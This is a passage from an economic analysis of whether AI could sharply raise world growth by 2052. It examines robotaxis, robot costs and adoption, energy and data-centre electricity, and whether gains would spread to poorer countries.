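| Los Angeles | Over 900 | Over 120 |
| Phoenix | Over 500 | 350 |
| Austin | Over 300 | 150 |
| Atlanta | Over 200 | Over 100 |
| Miami | Over 200 | 100 |

In late October, Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage across five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

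Growth in Waymo's rides has slowed. The company more than tripled its rides in 2025, to 15 million. *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that its co-chief executive expected more than a million paid rides a week by the end of 2026. According to Sacra, Waymo provided more than 400,000 rides a week in February and more than 500,000 in early November. Herger estimates about 4 million a month, which would nearly meet the target, but assumes 1.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area alone. The state regulator counted only about 1.5 million in all of California in September, Waymo's busiest month there.

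*Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses the same data. In the third quarter of 2026, remote staff assisted the cars about four times per 100 rides, or once every 200 miles. Counting even the slightest contact, Waymo reported 6.0 collisions per million miles, its lowest rate in seven quarters. But the cars drove 47.9% of their miles without a passenger, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter.

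Driverless-vehicle companies disclose little about how much they rely on remote staff. When a US senator asked seven of them how often these staff intervene, none would say, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Waymo (2026) did disclose that about 70 remote agents were on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The cars also need people to clean, charge and repair them, but people do very little of the driving.

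The effect on the economy is still tiny. If each car does the work of three drivers, 4,000 cars would replace about 12,000 people, fewer than one in 10,000 American workers. The business is also expensive to build. Hong reports that the Alphabet division containing Waymo and several smaller ventures lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million. Waymo's first autonomous cars were on the road more than 15 years ago, which shows how long it can take to turn an impressive demonstration into a large business.

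### What a robot costs per hour

Industrial robots cost about $31,000 each on average, based on the $16.7 billion value of a year's installations (*Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026*, 2026) divided by the 542,076 robots that factories installed in 2024. A working system also needs grippers, sensors, safety barriers and programming, so suppose it costs three times as much, or about $90,000. Suppose also that it lasts ten years, the buyer pays 8% interest, upkeep and power cost $9,000 a year, and one person supervises ten robots.

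The table compares this system with a worker who costs $30 an hour, as in a rich country, and one who costs $3.

| Cost per hour | High wage | Low wage |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | $30.00 | $3.00 |
| Robot running 6,000 hours a year: purchase and interest | $2.20 | $2.20 |
| Upkeep and power | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| Supervision | $3.00 | $0.30 |
| Total for the robot | $6.70 | $4.00 |
| Total if it runs only 2,000 hours a year | $14.20 | $11.50 |
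| Total at 6,000 hours if it works at half a person's speed, per hour of human work replaced | $13.50 | $8.10 |

At the high wage, the robot is much cheaper than a worker, even if it is slow or sits idle most of the day. At the low wage, it is more expensive in every case. If the system cost half as much to buy and maintain, though, the robot running 6,000 hours would be cheaper than the low-wage worker, at about $2.20 an hour. Running almost around the clock, the $90,000 robot breaks even at a wage of a little over $4 an hour.

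American factories nevertheless installed fewer than 39,000 industrial robots in 2025. They would surely have bought many more if a robot could do most factory jobs at a quarter of a worker's cost. The main obstacles in rich countries therefore seem to be robots' limited abilities and the cost of setting them up for small or changing jobs. Better AI could help a lot with both. In poorer countries, the price of robots also has to fall.

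Supervision can determine whether a robot costs less than a worker. If every humanoid needs its own remote operator at the high wage, the robot costs about $34 an hour, more than the worker. If the operator earns $3 an hour in another country, the total is under $7. Waymo already uses some remote staff overseas. Remote control could therefore spread before robots become fully independent, but output would still depend on the number of operators, because a person would be doing the work.

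### Taking over a tenth of physical work by 2040

Roughly 3.6 billion people work worldwide. If 2 billion of them do physical work, robots would have to replace 200 million workers to take over a tenth of it. A robot that works three shifts a day at human speed replaces three people. That is close to Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate of 3.3 per robot, although theirs measures lost jobs rather than work done. A slower robot, or one that runs a single shift, might replace only one person.

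The table shows what each case requires, starting from 5 million robots and 600,000 installations in 2025. It assumes that robots last ten years and that today's robots are replaced as they wear out.

| Path to 2040 | Yearly growth in installations | Installed in 2040 | Robots in use in 2040 | Extra share of physical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federation's forecast continues, three workers per robot | 7% | 1.7 million | 13 million | 1.2% |
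| A tenth of physical work, three workers per robot | 24% | 16 million | 72 million | 10% |
| A tenth of physical work, one worker per robot | 35% | 56 million | 205 million | 10% |

Robot installations only a little more than doubled in the decade to 2024, according to *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025), and in 2024 they were 2% below their 2022 peak. Other products have grown as fast as robots would need to. American car production rose about twentyfold between 1910 and 1923, or 26% a year. Worldwide smartphone sales grew about 32% a year from 2007 to 2016, from roughly 120 million to nearly 1.5 billion. But neither boom lasted the 15 years robots would need, and buyers already knew what a car or phone could do for them.

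Manufacturing capacity doesn't look like an insurmountable limit. The world makes about 90 million motor vehicles a year, and 16 million robots a year would be less than a fifth of that. At $90,000 each, they would cost $1.4 trillion a year, or about 1.2% of today's world output at market exchange rates. That is less than twice what the United States now spends on data centres each year. The case with one worker per robot would cost about $5 trillion a year, which is much harder to imagine unless prices fall.

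Even successful robots would add little to growth before 2040. Suppose wages for physical work are a fifth of world output and robots take over a tenth of that work, which accounts for 2% of output. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, robots doing this work for free would raise output by about 4%, even if everyone displaced found other work. Spread over 14 years, that is less than 0.3 percentage points a year, and the actual gain would be smaller because robots cost money.

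The effect could be much larger by 2052. If installations reached 16 million in 2040 and then grew by 15% a year, companies would install about 86 million robots in 2052, roughly the number of motor vehicles the world now makes each year. Nearly 500 million robots would be in use. If each did the work of three people, together they could do almost three-quarters of today's physical work. On the same generous assumptions, output would be about 37% higher, providing roughly half of the extra growth needed to reach $60,000 per person. For this to happen, robots would have to spread well beyond factories, into homes, farms and building sites, and become cheap enough to compete with workers who earn a few dollars an hour.

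## Cheaper energy

Robots and data centres run on electricity, and the 2023 forecasters named lower energy costs among the causes of a light take-off. According to the Metaculus report, they expected energy prices to be "significantly lower" by 2032, mainly because of solar and wind power. They were right that solar and wind technology would stay cheap. But energy is a small part of world spending, so even very cheap energy would probably provide only a fraction of the extra growth in a light take-off.

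### Solar, wind and batteries since 2010

Analysts usually compare power plants by levelised cost, which is the cost of building, financing and running a plant divided by the electricity it produces over its life. The table gives world averages in 2025 dollars from *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), a study for the International Renewable Energy Agency. A megawatt-hour (MWh) is roughly how much electricity an American household uses in a month.

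| Technology | 2010 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power, per MWh | About $410 | $44 | −89% |
| Onshore wind, per MWh | $114 | $33 | −71% |
| Offshore wind, per MWh | About $210 | $78 | −63% |
| Large batteries, per kilowatt-hour of storage | About $2,800 | $140 | −95% |

More than 90% of the large renewable projects that opened in 2025 produced electricity more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil-fuel plant. Battery prices are still falling fast, by almost 30% in 2025 alone. But solar power cost $44 per megawatt-hour in both 2024 and 2025, because higher financing costs cancelled out a 6% fall in construction costs. Low costs in China also pull the global averages down. Outside China, solar power costs $55 and onshore wind $51.

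Finance matters so much because a solar plant burns no fuel, so nearly all the spending comes at the start. Dardour and colleagues estimate that investors require a real return of about 3% a year in the United States or Australia and more than 10% in the riskiest countries. A plant with the average building cost of $667 per kilowatt, average output and a 25-year life must earn $27 per MWh to repay its building cost with a 3% return, but $52 with a 10% return. A sunny country with expensive credit may therefore not have cheap solar power.

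### How learning curves work

Most cost projections use a learning curve, a pattern that the engineer Theodore Wright described for aircraft factories in 1936. Each time the total amount ever built doubles, the cost falls by a fixed percentage:

cost = starting cost × (total built ÷ starting total)^(−b)

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

Dardour and colleagues estimate a learning rate of about 34% for building solar plants, which makes b equal to 0.6, and 25% for onshore wind. In their model, lower costs also speed up construction, which lowers costs again. They adjust the results for local obstacles such as wages and permits. They project that the cost of building a solar plant will fall from $667 per kilowatt to $351 by 2035. That is a fall of about 6% a year, compared with 13% a year since 2010. They project that the cost of onshore wind will fall by only 19% over the decade.

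The solar projection doesn't require faster construction. At a 34% learning rate, reaching $351 takes about one and a half doublings, from 2,392 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity to about 7,000. The world added 511 GW in 2025 and at that pace would reach that capacity by the end of 2034.

The learning rate is less certain. Estimates range from 15% in Brazil to 49% in Europe, with China at 22%. Europe's figure is probably so high because it bought panels that had become cheap through construction elsewhere. A learning curve also can't separate the effect of experience from other causes of lower prices. Panel prices fell by about two-thirds from 2022 to 2024, mainly because Chinese manufacturers had built so many factories that they were selling at close to cost. They can't repeat that price cut from today's prices. But official forecasters underestimated the fall in solar costs for many years,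 so costs could easily be lower than projected.

### From the power plant to the bill

Solar panels produce most at midday, when many grids already have more power than they can use. In South Australia and California, wholesale electricity prices were below zero for about 20% of hours in the first half of 2026, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026). During the June heatwaves, midday and evening prices in several European markets differed by as much as $600 per MWh.

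Storage closes part of this gap but adds to the cost. With enough batteries and extra panels to deliver power 95% of the time, solar electricity cost $54–82 per MWh at good sites in 2025. Dardour and colleagues expect this cost to fall by about 40% by 2035. One complex in the United Arab Emirates will use 5.2 GW of panels and 19 GWh of batteries to supply a steady 1 GW at about $70 per MWh. Cloudier places need more panels and batteries, and every grid needs another source for the hours that solar and storage don't cover.

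Users also pay for networks and taxes. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* estimates that yearly grid investment needs to rise 50% by 2030. The figures below are invented, but they show how generation costs can fall a lot while a bill barely changes.

| Part of the bill, per MWh | Before | After generation costs halve |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | $80 | $40 |
| Extra storage and backup | – | $20 |
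| Networks | $70 | $80 |
| Taxes and suppliers' costs | $50 | $50 |
| Total | $200 | $190 |

Energy has become more expensive in 2026. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz temporarily removed almost 20% of the world's supply of liquefied natural gas. In the second quarter, wholesale electricity prices were more than 30% higher than a year earlier in the European Union and Japan, and roughly unchanged in the United States. In Australia they were about 45% lower because of strong renewable output and new batteries. Australia's lower prices are evidence that renewables can lower wholesale prices, though these are only part of a customer's bill.

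*Four Futures for Powering Growth in the New Economy* (World Economic Forum, 2026) cites a World Bank forecast that world energy prices will rise 24% in 2026. Even in the most favourable of its four scenarios, prices decline towards 2035 but don't drop sharply across the whole energy system. The scenarios come from discussions with company strategists and experts, so they deserve limited weight. Still, the Metaculus forecasters' prediction of much cheaper energy by 2032 now looks doubtful.

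Cheap electricity also can't lower most energy costs until people use it in place of fuel. Electricity supplies only about a fifth of the energy that households and firms use, and most of the rest is fuel burned in vehicles, boilers and furnaces. Electric cars already account for about a quarter of new car sales, according to the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources*. But Evans (2026) reports in *IEA*, an article on the agency's latest *World Energy Outlook*, that renewables will become the world's largest energy source only in the early 2040s. Oil, gas and coal will therefore affect energy costs for much of the period to 2052.

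### What halving the price would add

Suppose energy accounts for 6% of the world's costs and its price halves. If Hulten's theorem holds at each small step of the fall, and energy's share stays at 6% throughout, the total gain is

2^0.06 − 1 = 4.2%

This adds 0.16 percentage points a year to growth over the 26 years to 2052. Firms would also invest in more machines and buildings, which would bring the gain to about 6%, or 0.24 points a year. World GDP per person in 2052 would then be about $33,700, compared with $31,700 under business as usual and $60,000 in a light take-off. If energy accounted for 10% of costs, as it may when oil is expensive, the gain before counting the extra machines and buildings would be about 7%.

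Halving only the cost of generating electricity would raise output much less. The world used 28,600 million MWh in 2025. If users paid an average of $120 per MWh and half of that covered generation, generation cost about 1.5% of world output. Halving that cost would raise output by about 1%.

The size of the gain also depends on how much more energy people use as it gets cheaper. The next table applies the earlier formula for the elasticity of substitution to energy and everything else, and leaves out extra capital.

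| Elasticity | Price halves | Price falls 90% | Energy becomes free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.4% | 7.3% | 9.2% |
| 0.5 | 3.6% | 8.7% | 13.2% |
| 1 | 4.2% | 14.8% | No limit |
| 2 | 6.0% | 54% | No limit |

At an elasticity of 0.5, free energy would add about half a percentage point a year to growth until 2052, less than a quarter of the extra 2.2 points in a light take-off. Cheap energy alone would get the world to $60,000 per person only if the elasticity were about 2 and the price of all energy, including fuel, fell by about 90%. The initial gain of 54% would grow to about 91% as capital built up.

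Past spending suggests an elasticity below one. Americans spent about 8% of GDP on energy in 1970, more than 13% in 1981 and about 6% in the late 1990s. This share rose and fell with the price of energy. If the elasticity had been above one, the share would have fallen when the price rose.

### New uses for cheap energy

Optimists reply that these estimates come from a world where energy has never been very cheap. The National's *Our children in 2100 will inherit today's energy decisions* (2025) lists uses that could grow, including desalination, indoor farms, synthetic materials, electric air taxis and outdoor air conditioning. New uses would raise the elasticity, because people would spend the savings on things they don't buy now.

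Artificial light is a good precedent for cheaper energy. The economic historians Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson found that its price in Britain fell to less than a thousandth of its 1800 level by 2000, while the amount each person used rose several thousandfold. Much of that increase came from higher incomes, though, and most of what people now do under electric light was not available at any price in 1800.

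Many of the proposed uses for cheap energy also need expensive equipment. Removing the salt from a cubic metre of seawater takes 3–4 kilowatt-hours, which cost about 30 cents at $80 per MWh. Building and maintaining the plant usually costs at least as much as the electricity. Free electricity would make desalinated water affordable for more cities, but most farmers would still find it too expensive for irrigation.

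*Clean Growth* (2023), by Costas Arkolakis and Conor Walsh, presents the best-known economic model of cheap renewables. It covers electricity grids, trade and growth around the world, and allows for differences in sunlight and wind by place and time. In its projections, electricity prices fall by roughly 20–80% by 2040, depending on local conditions, and wages rise by about 2–3%. This wage gain is worthwhile but equals only a little over a year of the extra growth in a light take-off. It is also close to the result of the simple calculation, even though the model lets production move to places with cheap power.

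### Oil shocks and electrification

Recessions followed the oil shocks of the 1970s, which suggests that energy matters more than its share of costs implies. This is mainly because people can't quickly replace cars, boilers and factories that need fuel, so a shortage forces them to stop doing valuable things. David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi found in 2019 that allowing for this roughly tripled the estimated damage to world output from those shocks.

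But the same inflexibility makes cheap energy less helpful. At an elasticity of 0.3, doubling the price lowers output by 5.1%, while halving it raises output by only 3.4%. The price of crude oil fell by more than half between mid-2014 and early 2016, but world growth did not speed up.

The Hormuz crisis is a recent test of how much energy prices affect growth. The International Energy Agency calls it the "largest energy shock in history", yet the World Economic Forum cites an International Monetary Fund projection of 3.1% growth in world output for 2026. That is slightly above 2% per person, or business as usual. The final figure may be worse, but if energy prices largely determined growth, a shock of this size would probably have done far more damage.

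Electrification had a larger effect than cheaper fuel, since the big gains in American factories came from rearranging machines around small electric motors. Factories in rich countries already have this more useful form of energy. Results from places that lacked electricity are mixed. A study of Brazil by Molly Lipscomb, Mushfiq Mobarak and Tania Barham found large gains from electrification over several decades. In Kenya, Kenneth Lee, Edward Miguel and Catherine Wolfram randomly offered rural households subsidized connections and found little economic benefit in the first few years. Many of these households could not afford appliances, so getting connected did not by itself change how they worked.

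### Growth without much more energy

Rich countries have grown for decades without using more energy per person. American energy use per person has fallen by about a fifth since 2000, while GDP per person has risen by more than a third. Worldwide, energy use per person grew far more slowly than output in the twelve years before the pandemic, by only 0.4% a year according to the Metaculus report.

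American energy use per person stopped rising in the 1970s, around the time productivity growth slowed. In *Where Is My Flying Car?*, J. Storrs Hall argues that expensive energy and heavy regulation of nuclear power kept people from developing faster transport and other technologies that use a lot of energy. But real energy prices mostly fell from the early 1980s to the late 1990s, and American productivity growth still stayed slow until 1995. Energy use per person also stayed flat during the productivity boom of 1995–2004, so faster growth does not require people to use more energy.

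AI may weaken the link further, because it mostly affects office work in rich countries, and that work uses little energy per dollar of output. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that growth caused by AI would raise world energy demand by only 1–4% by 2035. Energy will probably contribute little to any faster growth from AI over the next decade, unless a lack of electricity holds AI back.

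### Data centres and the grid

Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and those built for AI used 50% more. The IEA projects that electricity use by all data centres will rise from 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, each a million MWh) in 2025 to 950 in 2030, about 3% of world demand. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* gives the agency's forecast that total demand will rise by 5,400 TWh over the same period. Data centres account for less than a tenth of that increase. Factories, electric cars, air conditioning and heating make up most of the rest. Total demand grew by 3% in 2025, and the IEA expects it to grow by 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027.

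Data centres are hard to supply with power because they are very large, cluster in a few places and are built faster than the grid can grow. In the United States, power projects that started up in 2023 had typically waited about five years after applying for a grid connection, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Slow permits and connections also help explain why solar power costs more in the United States ($62 per MWh) than in China ($36).

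Gas plants are no longer a quick alternative. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, and buyers now wait five to seven years for many models. The cost of building an efficient gas plant has roughly doubled, to about $2,400 per kilowatt in the United States, partly because of demand from data centres. AI is thus making gas power more expensive while solar power and batteries get cheaper.

Data centres can raise or lower electricity prices. Where a grid has spare capacity, a large, steady customer can lower everyone's bills by sharing the fixed costs. Where supply is tight, the grid needs new plants and lines, and other users may have to pay for them. If fossil fuels supply much of the extra power, data centres also worsen climate change. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, estimate that with little effort to cut emissions, the added climate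 damage would cancel a fifth to a quarter of AI's economic gains.

### Could electricity limit AI before 2032?

The price of electricity is unlikely to stop AI companies from expanding, and they would pay double to get power sooner. At $80 per MWh, all the electricity data centres used in 2025 would have cost about $39 billion, less than a tenth of what the largest technology companies invested that year.

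The amount of electricity available is a more serious limit. The IEA projects that AI data centres will use about three times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025. If chips do 40% more computing per unit of electricity each year, roughly their recent pace, AI computing power could grow about 16-fold over those five years, doubling every 15 months. The world's stock of AI computing power has been doubling every seven months, and five more years at that rate would multiply it by about 380.

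This comparison doesn't prove that electricity will be the main limit. The agency's projection also reflects shortages of memory chips and doubts about finance, and companies might use more electricity if they could get the chips. Some companies are building their own gas plants, which could supply 15–27 GW by 2030. Supplying the extra 465 TWh that data centres need by then would take about 53 complexes like the one in the United Arab Emirates. Their panels would equal roughly half of the solar capacity added worldwide in 2025, and their batteries about three years of installations at the 2025 rate. Suitable land, permits and connections would be harder to get than panels.

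Slower growth in computing would also affect some uses of AI much more than others. The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, so firms could keep adopting AI for tasks it can already do. But agents and video generation can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than simple text. Slower growth would most limit the training of larger models and the running of millions of AI researchers. Before 2032, limited electricity therefore seems more likely to prevent the fastest scenarios for automated research than to keep AI from spreading through ordinary offices.

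### Fusion and new reactors

Fusion companies have promised electricity within a few years. Helion agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft from 2028, and Commonwealth Fusion Systems has aimed to open a plant in Virginia in the early 2030s. Independent timelines are later. The US National Academies suggested in 2021 that a pilot plant could produce electricity between 2035 and 2040, and ITER, the international test reactor in France, is not scheduled to run on full fusion fuel until 2039. The Metaculus forecasters saw only a small chance of commercial fusion by 2052. Even a working fusion plant would have to compete with solar power at $44 per MWh, and fuel would be only a small part of the plant's cost.

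Advanced fission reactors should arrive sooner. TerraPower has aimed to open one in Wyoming around 2030, and Google has agreed to buy power from small reactors that Kairos Power wants to start by 2030. In a 2025 study, the International Energy Agency also considered first commercial projects around 2030 plausible, but it expected small reactors to reach only about 40 GW by 2050 under existing policies. These would produce less than half as much electricity as the solar plants added worldwide in 2025. Conventional reactors will probably contribute more for some time. Razzouk (2026) reports in *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* that construction began on more than 12 GW of nuclear capacity in 2025, but large reactors often take so long to build that much of it may not produce power before 2032.

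## Whether gains would spread to poorer countries

Advanced economies have 13.9% of the world's people and produce 39.4% of its output, according to the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026). Nearly all the estimates of AI's effect on growth cover one or a few of these economies, but the Metaculus question is about the world average. A light take-off will be very hard to reach unless growth also speeds up in the poorer countries that produce the other 60% of output.

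### How world growth breaks down

World growth per person depends on how fast income grows in each region and on where the world's people live. Approximately,

world growth per person = sum of (output share × growth per person) + sum of (output share − population share) × population growth

The second calculation estimates the effect of population shifting towards poorer countries. If no country's average income changes but more of the world's people live in poor countries, the world average falls. *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye, 2026) uses United Nations projections in which the population of sub-Saharan Africa, excluding South Africa, doubles between 2017 and 2050 to about 1.5 billion, while China's falls by 10%. When the paper's figures for other regions are included, the shift lowers world growth by about 0.3 percentage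 points a year.

The table combines it with the IMF's output shares for 2025. The growth rates are round figures chosen to be close to recent experience.

| Region | Share of world output | Share of population | Growth per person | Contribution to world growth, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 39.4% | 13.9% | 1.5% | 0.6 |
| China | 19.6% | 17.5% | 4% | 0.8 |
| India | 8.2% | 18.2% | 5% | 0.4 |
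| Sub-Saharan Africa | 3.6% | 14.9% | 1.5% | 0.1 |
| Everyone else | 29.2% | 35.5% | 2% | 0.6 |
| Population shift | – | – | – | −0.3 |
| World | 100% | 100% | – | 2.1 |

If every region grew at the frontier rate of 1.5%, the world would also grow at 1.5%, apart from the effect of the population shift. Catch-up growth adds another 0.9 percentage points, and China accounts for more than half of that.

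Two extra points of growth in every advanced economy would add 0.39 × 2, or about 0.8 points, to the world rate. By 2052 world GDP per person would be roughly $38,000, about a fifth higher than under business as usual. If growth in poorer countries did not speed up, advanced economies would at first have to grow by about 7% a year per person to bring world growth to 4.2%.

The world average barely reflects how the poorest people fare. An extra percentage point of growth across sub-Saharan Africa would matter a great deal to more than a billion people but add only 0.04 points to world growth.

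### How fast technologies reach poorer countries

Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied the spread of 15 technologies across 166 countries over two centuries. In a 2010 paper, they found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. The lag fell from more than a century for steamships to less than twenty years for personal computers. They attributed at least a quarter of the income differences between countries to when technologies arrived.

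In later work, Comin and Martí Mestieri found that poor countries had closed much of the gap with rich countries in how soon they adopted new technologies, but had fallen further behind in how intensively they used them. For example, a country may have had tractors for decades while most of its farmers still work by hand. If AI follows this pattern, it could reach every country quickly and still do little for growth in many of them.

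AI has arrived quickly. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates the share of working-age people who use AI in 147 economies, using anonymous data from Microsoft products, adjusted for differences in access to devices. The table compares richer countries (the "Global North") with poorer ones (the "Global South"). The 2025 and early 2026 figures come from two reports, Microsoft (2026) and Microsoft (2026). The latest figures come from 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on Microsoft's data.

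| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap, points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the divide as widening, which is true in percentage points, but the ratio of use in the North to use in the South has barely changed. If use in the North rose steadily after the release of ChatGPT, it passed the South's current level of 16% in about mid-2024, so the South is roughly two years behind. That is a very short lag by historical standards. At its recent pace, though, the South will need four to five years to reach the North's current level.

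Income explains only part of the difference in AI use between countries. In the second quarter of 2026, 64.3% of working-age people used AI in Singapore, 33.0% in the United States and 24.7% in Japan. Microsoft attributes some of the recent growth in AI use in Asia to better performance in Asian languages, and the language barrier should keep shrinking.

These figures count users, so someone who asks a chatbot one question counts as much as a programmer who runs agents all day. They can't show whether poorer countries are falling behind in how heavily people use AI. Price could easily hold those countries back. A $20 monthly subscription costs less than an hour's pay for someone earning $30 an hour but nearly seven hours' pay for someone earning $3, and heavy use of agents costs far more.

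Investment in AI is much more concentrated than its use. The United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net demand for imports of chips and other AI equipment, according to IMF figures in Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026). In April, 54 countries accounted for 95% of growth, rather than 32. The higher oil price explains part of this concentration of growth, so it isn't a clean measure of AI's effect. Poorer countries can rent computing power abroad, but they still need reliable electricity and internet access to use it.

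### Cheap advice in health, farming and schooling

Poor countries have few doctors, farm advisers and well-trained teachers, so AI advice could be worth more there than in places where people can already see an expert. People need only a phone to use it.

Early results are promising but uneven. In a 2025 study of nearly 40,000 visits to Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi, clinicians with an AI assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without one. Patients' reports of recovery did not differ clearly between the two groups. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, helped run the study.

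World Bank researchers tested a six-week after-school programme in Nigeria in which pupils used a chatbot with a teacher's guidance. Test scores rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, a large effect for such a short programme. But the comparison group had no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the extra teaching time.

The better evidence on farming predates generative AI. In 2019 Raissa Fabregas, Michael Kremer and Frank Schilbach combined trials of advice sent by mobile phone to farmers in India and sub-Saharan Africa, and found that it raised yields by about 4%. AI might help more because it can answer a farmer's own questions. But when researchers gave small business owners in Kenya an AI mentor, the stronger businesses improved and the weaker ones did worse, with no clear gain on average.

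Even widespread success would add little to the world average. If farms produce a fifth of output in sub-Saharan Africa, a 4% rise in yields increases the region's output by 0.8% and the world's by 0.03%. Better schooling could add more, but slowly. Suppose that from 2030 everyone who starts work in poorer countries has learned enough to produce 10% more. By 2052 they would make up about half of the workforce, raising those countries' output by about 5%, or 0.2 percentage points of extra growth a year. Healthier and better-educated people would still be much better off, partly in ways that GDP doesn't measure.

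### Factories and call centres

Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China grew quickly by exporting goods that their workers could make cheaply. Automation threatens this route because low wages matter less when a product needs little labour. Suppose a shirt takes half an hour to sew. The labour costs $15 in a country where wages are $30 an hour and $1.50 where they are $3, so the poorer country has an advantage of $13.50 per shirt. If machines cut the work by 90% in both countries, the advantage shrinks to $1.35, and shipping, tariffs and slower delivery could easily cost more than that.

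Evidence on industrial robots is mixed. Marius Faber found that robots in American factories reduced employment in the parts of Mexico that exported competing goods. But Erhan Artuc, Paulo Bastos and Bob Rijkers found that as rich countries used more robots, they imported more from poorer ones, because their growing factories needed more parts and materials. Robots still can't sew most clothes cheaply, so they probably won't threaten the clothing industry, where many poor countries start to industrialize, for some years.

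Call centres face the problem sooner. Worldwide employment in them is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs. Employment has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, most steeply in the latest, after 62 quarters without such a fall. In middle-income countries, call-centre jobs grew in line with other office work until ChatGPT was released. They have since stalled or declined while other office work kept growing.

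The timing is consistent with AI causing the fall but doesn't prove it. Companies also hired heavily during the pandemic, and the fall began in rich countries, where offshoring may have contributed. In middle-income countries, only 10.8% of the call-centre workers who changed jobs moved into technical support, customer success (helping clients get value from a product), or software and data, where median pay was 7–13% higher. Half moved into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay.

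The industry was still growing in 2025 in the Philippines, one of its largest centres. The country's industry association reported about 60,000 new jobs in contact centres and other business services that year, according to *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (The Straits Times, 2026). The two findings are compatible because the association counts accounting and other office services as well as call centres, and the Philippines may be gaining work that richer countries are losing.

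AI can also help poorer countries export services. Fortune (2026) cites research in which an early AI tool for translating eBay listings raised exports by 17.5%. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, suggests that better translation is now having a similar effect on labour by making it easier to hire people abroad. But this advantage lasts only while companies need people to handle calls. HCAMag's *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* describes how Commonwealth Bank of Australia scaled back an offshore contract after introducing AI. Hundreds of workers lost their jobs, but the bank had no formal layoffs to report because they were contractors.

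Losing outsourced work to automation would have a tiny direct effect on world growth. Outsourcing earns the Philippines about 8% of its GDP, so losing all of it would be a disaster for the country but would lower world output by less than 0.1%. The larger risk is that countries such as Ethiopia or Bangladesh lose a way of catching up with richer countries while they still need it.

### When low wages make automation unprofitable

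Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye model this problem for 17 regions covering more than 150 countries. Every year, each region chooses between its old production method and a frontier method that uses more capital and fewer workers. Capital moves freely between regions, and people decide how much to work and save over lives of up to 100 years.

A low-wage region might keep an older production method because the newer one would cost more. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a batch of goods takes 30 hours of labour and 10 hours of machine time with the old method, and 10 hours of labour and 30 of machine time with the new one. Machine time costs $10 an hour. At a wage of $30, the new method cuts the cost from $1,000 to $600. At a wage of $3, it raises the cost from $190 to $330. The new method saves money only where an hour of labour costs more than an hour of machine time. If an investment boom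 elsewhere pushes the cost of machine time to $15 an hour, a region with a wage of $12 will also keep the old method.

In the business-as-usual scenario, owners of capital receive 37% of American income by 2050, up from 34% in 2017. Their share reaches 44% in the "Accelerating AI" scenario and 60% in the "Transformative AI" scenario. The table gives the results for 2050 in trillions of 2017 dollars, and the last row shows world output divided by the projected population.

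| Output in 2050 | Business as usual | Accelerating AI | Transformative AI | Effect of transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 46.0 | 54.2 | 87.5 | +90% |
| China | 61.9 | 60.6 | 51.2 | −17% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa, without South Africa | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.0 | −20% |
| World | 321.7 | 322.9 | 328.1 | +2% |
| World GDP per person | $34,600 | $34,800 | $35,300 | +2% |

In a scenario with transformative AI, American GDP per person grows by 4.2% a year from 2017 to 2050, a light take-off, but the world average hardly changes. Output outside the United States is 13% lower than under business as usual, because the United States attracts capital that other regions would have used. The world interest rate in 2050 is 7.4% instead of 2.8%. China adopts the frontier method in 2042 instead of 2024, and India and sub-Saharan Africa don't adopt it this century.

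If every region gained as much as the United States, world GDP per person would reach about $66,000 in 2050. Whether the gains spread therefore determines whether the world sees business as usual or more than a light take-off. Even fertility has a larger effect than transformative AI in this model. If women everywhere had half a child fewer than the UN expects, output per person in 2050 would be 9.5% higher, mainly because there would be fewer children to support.

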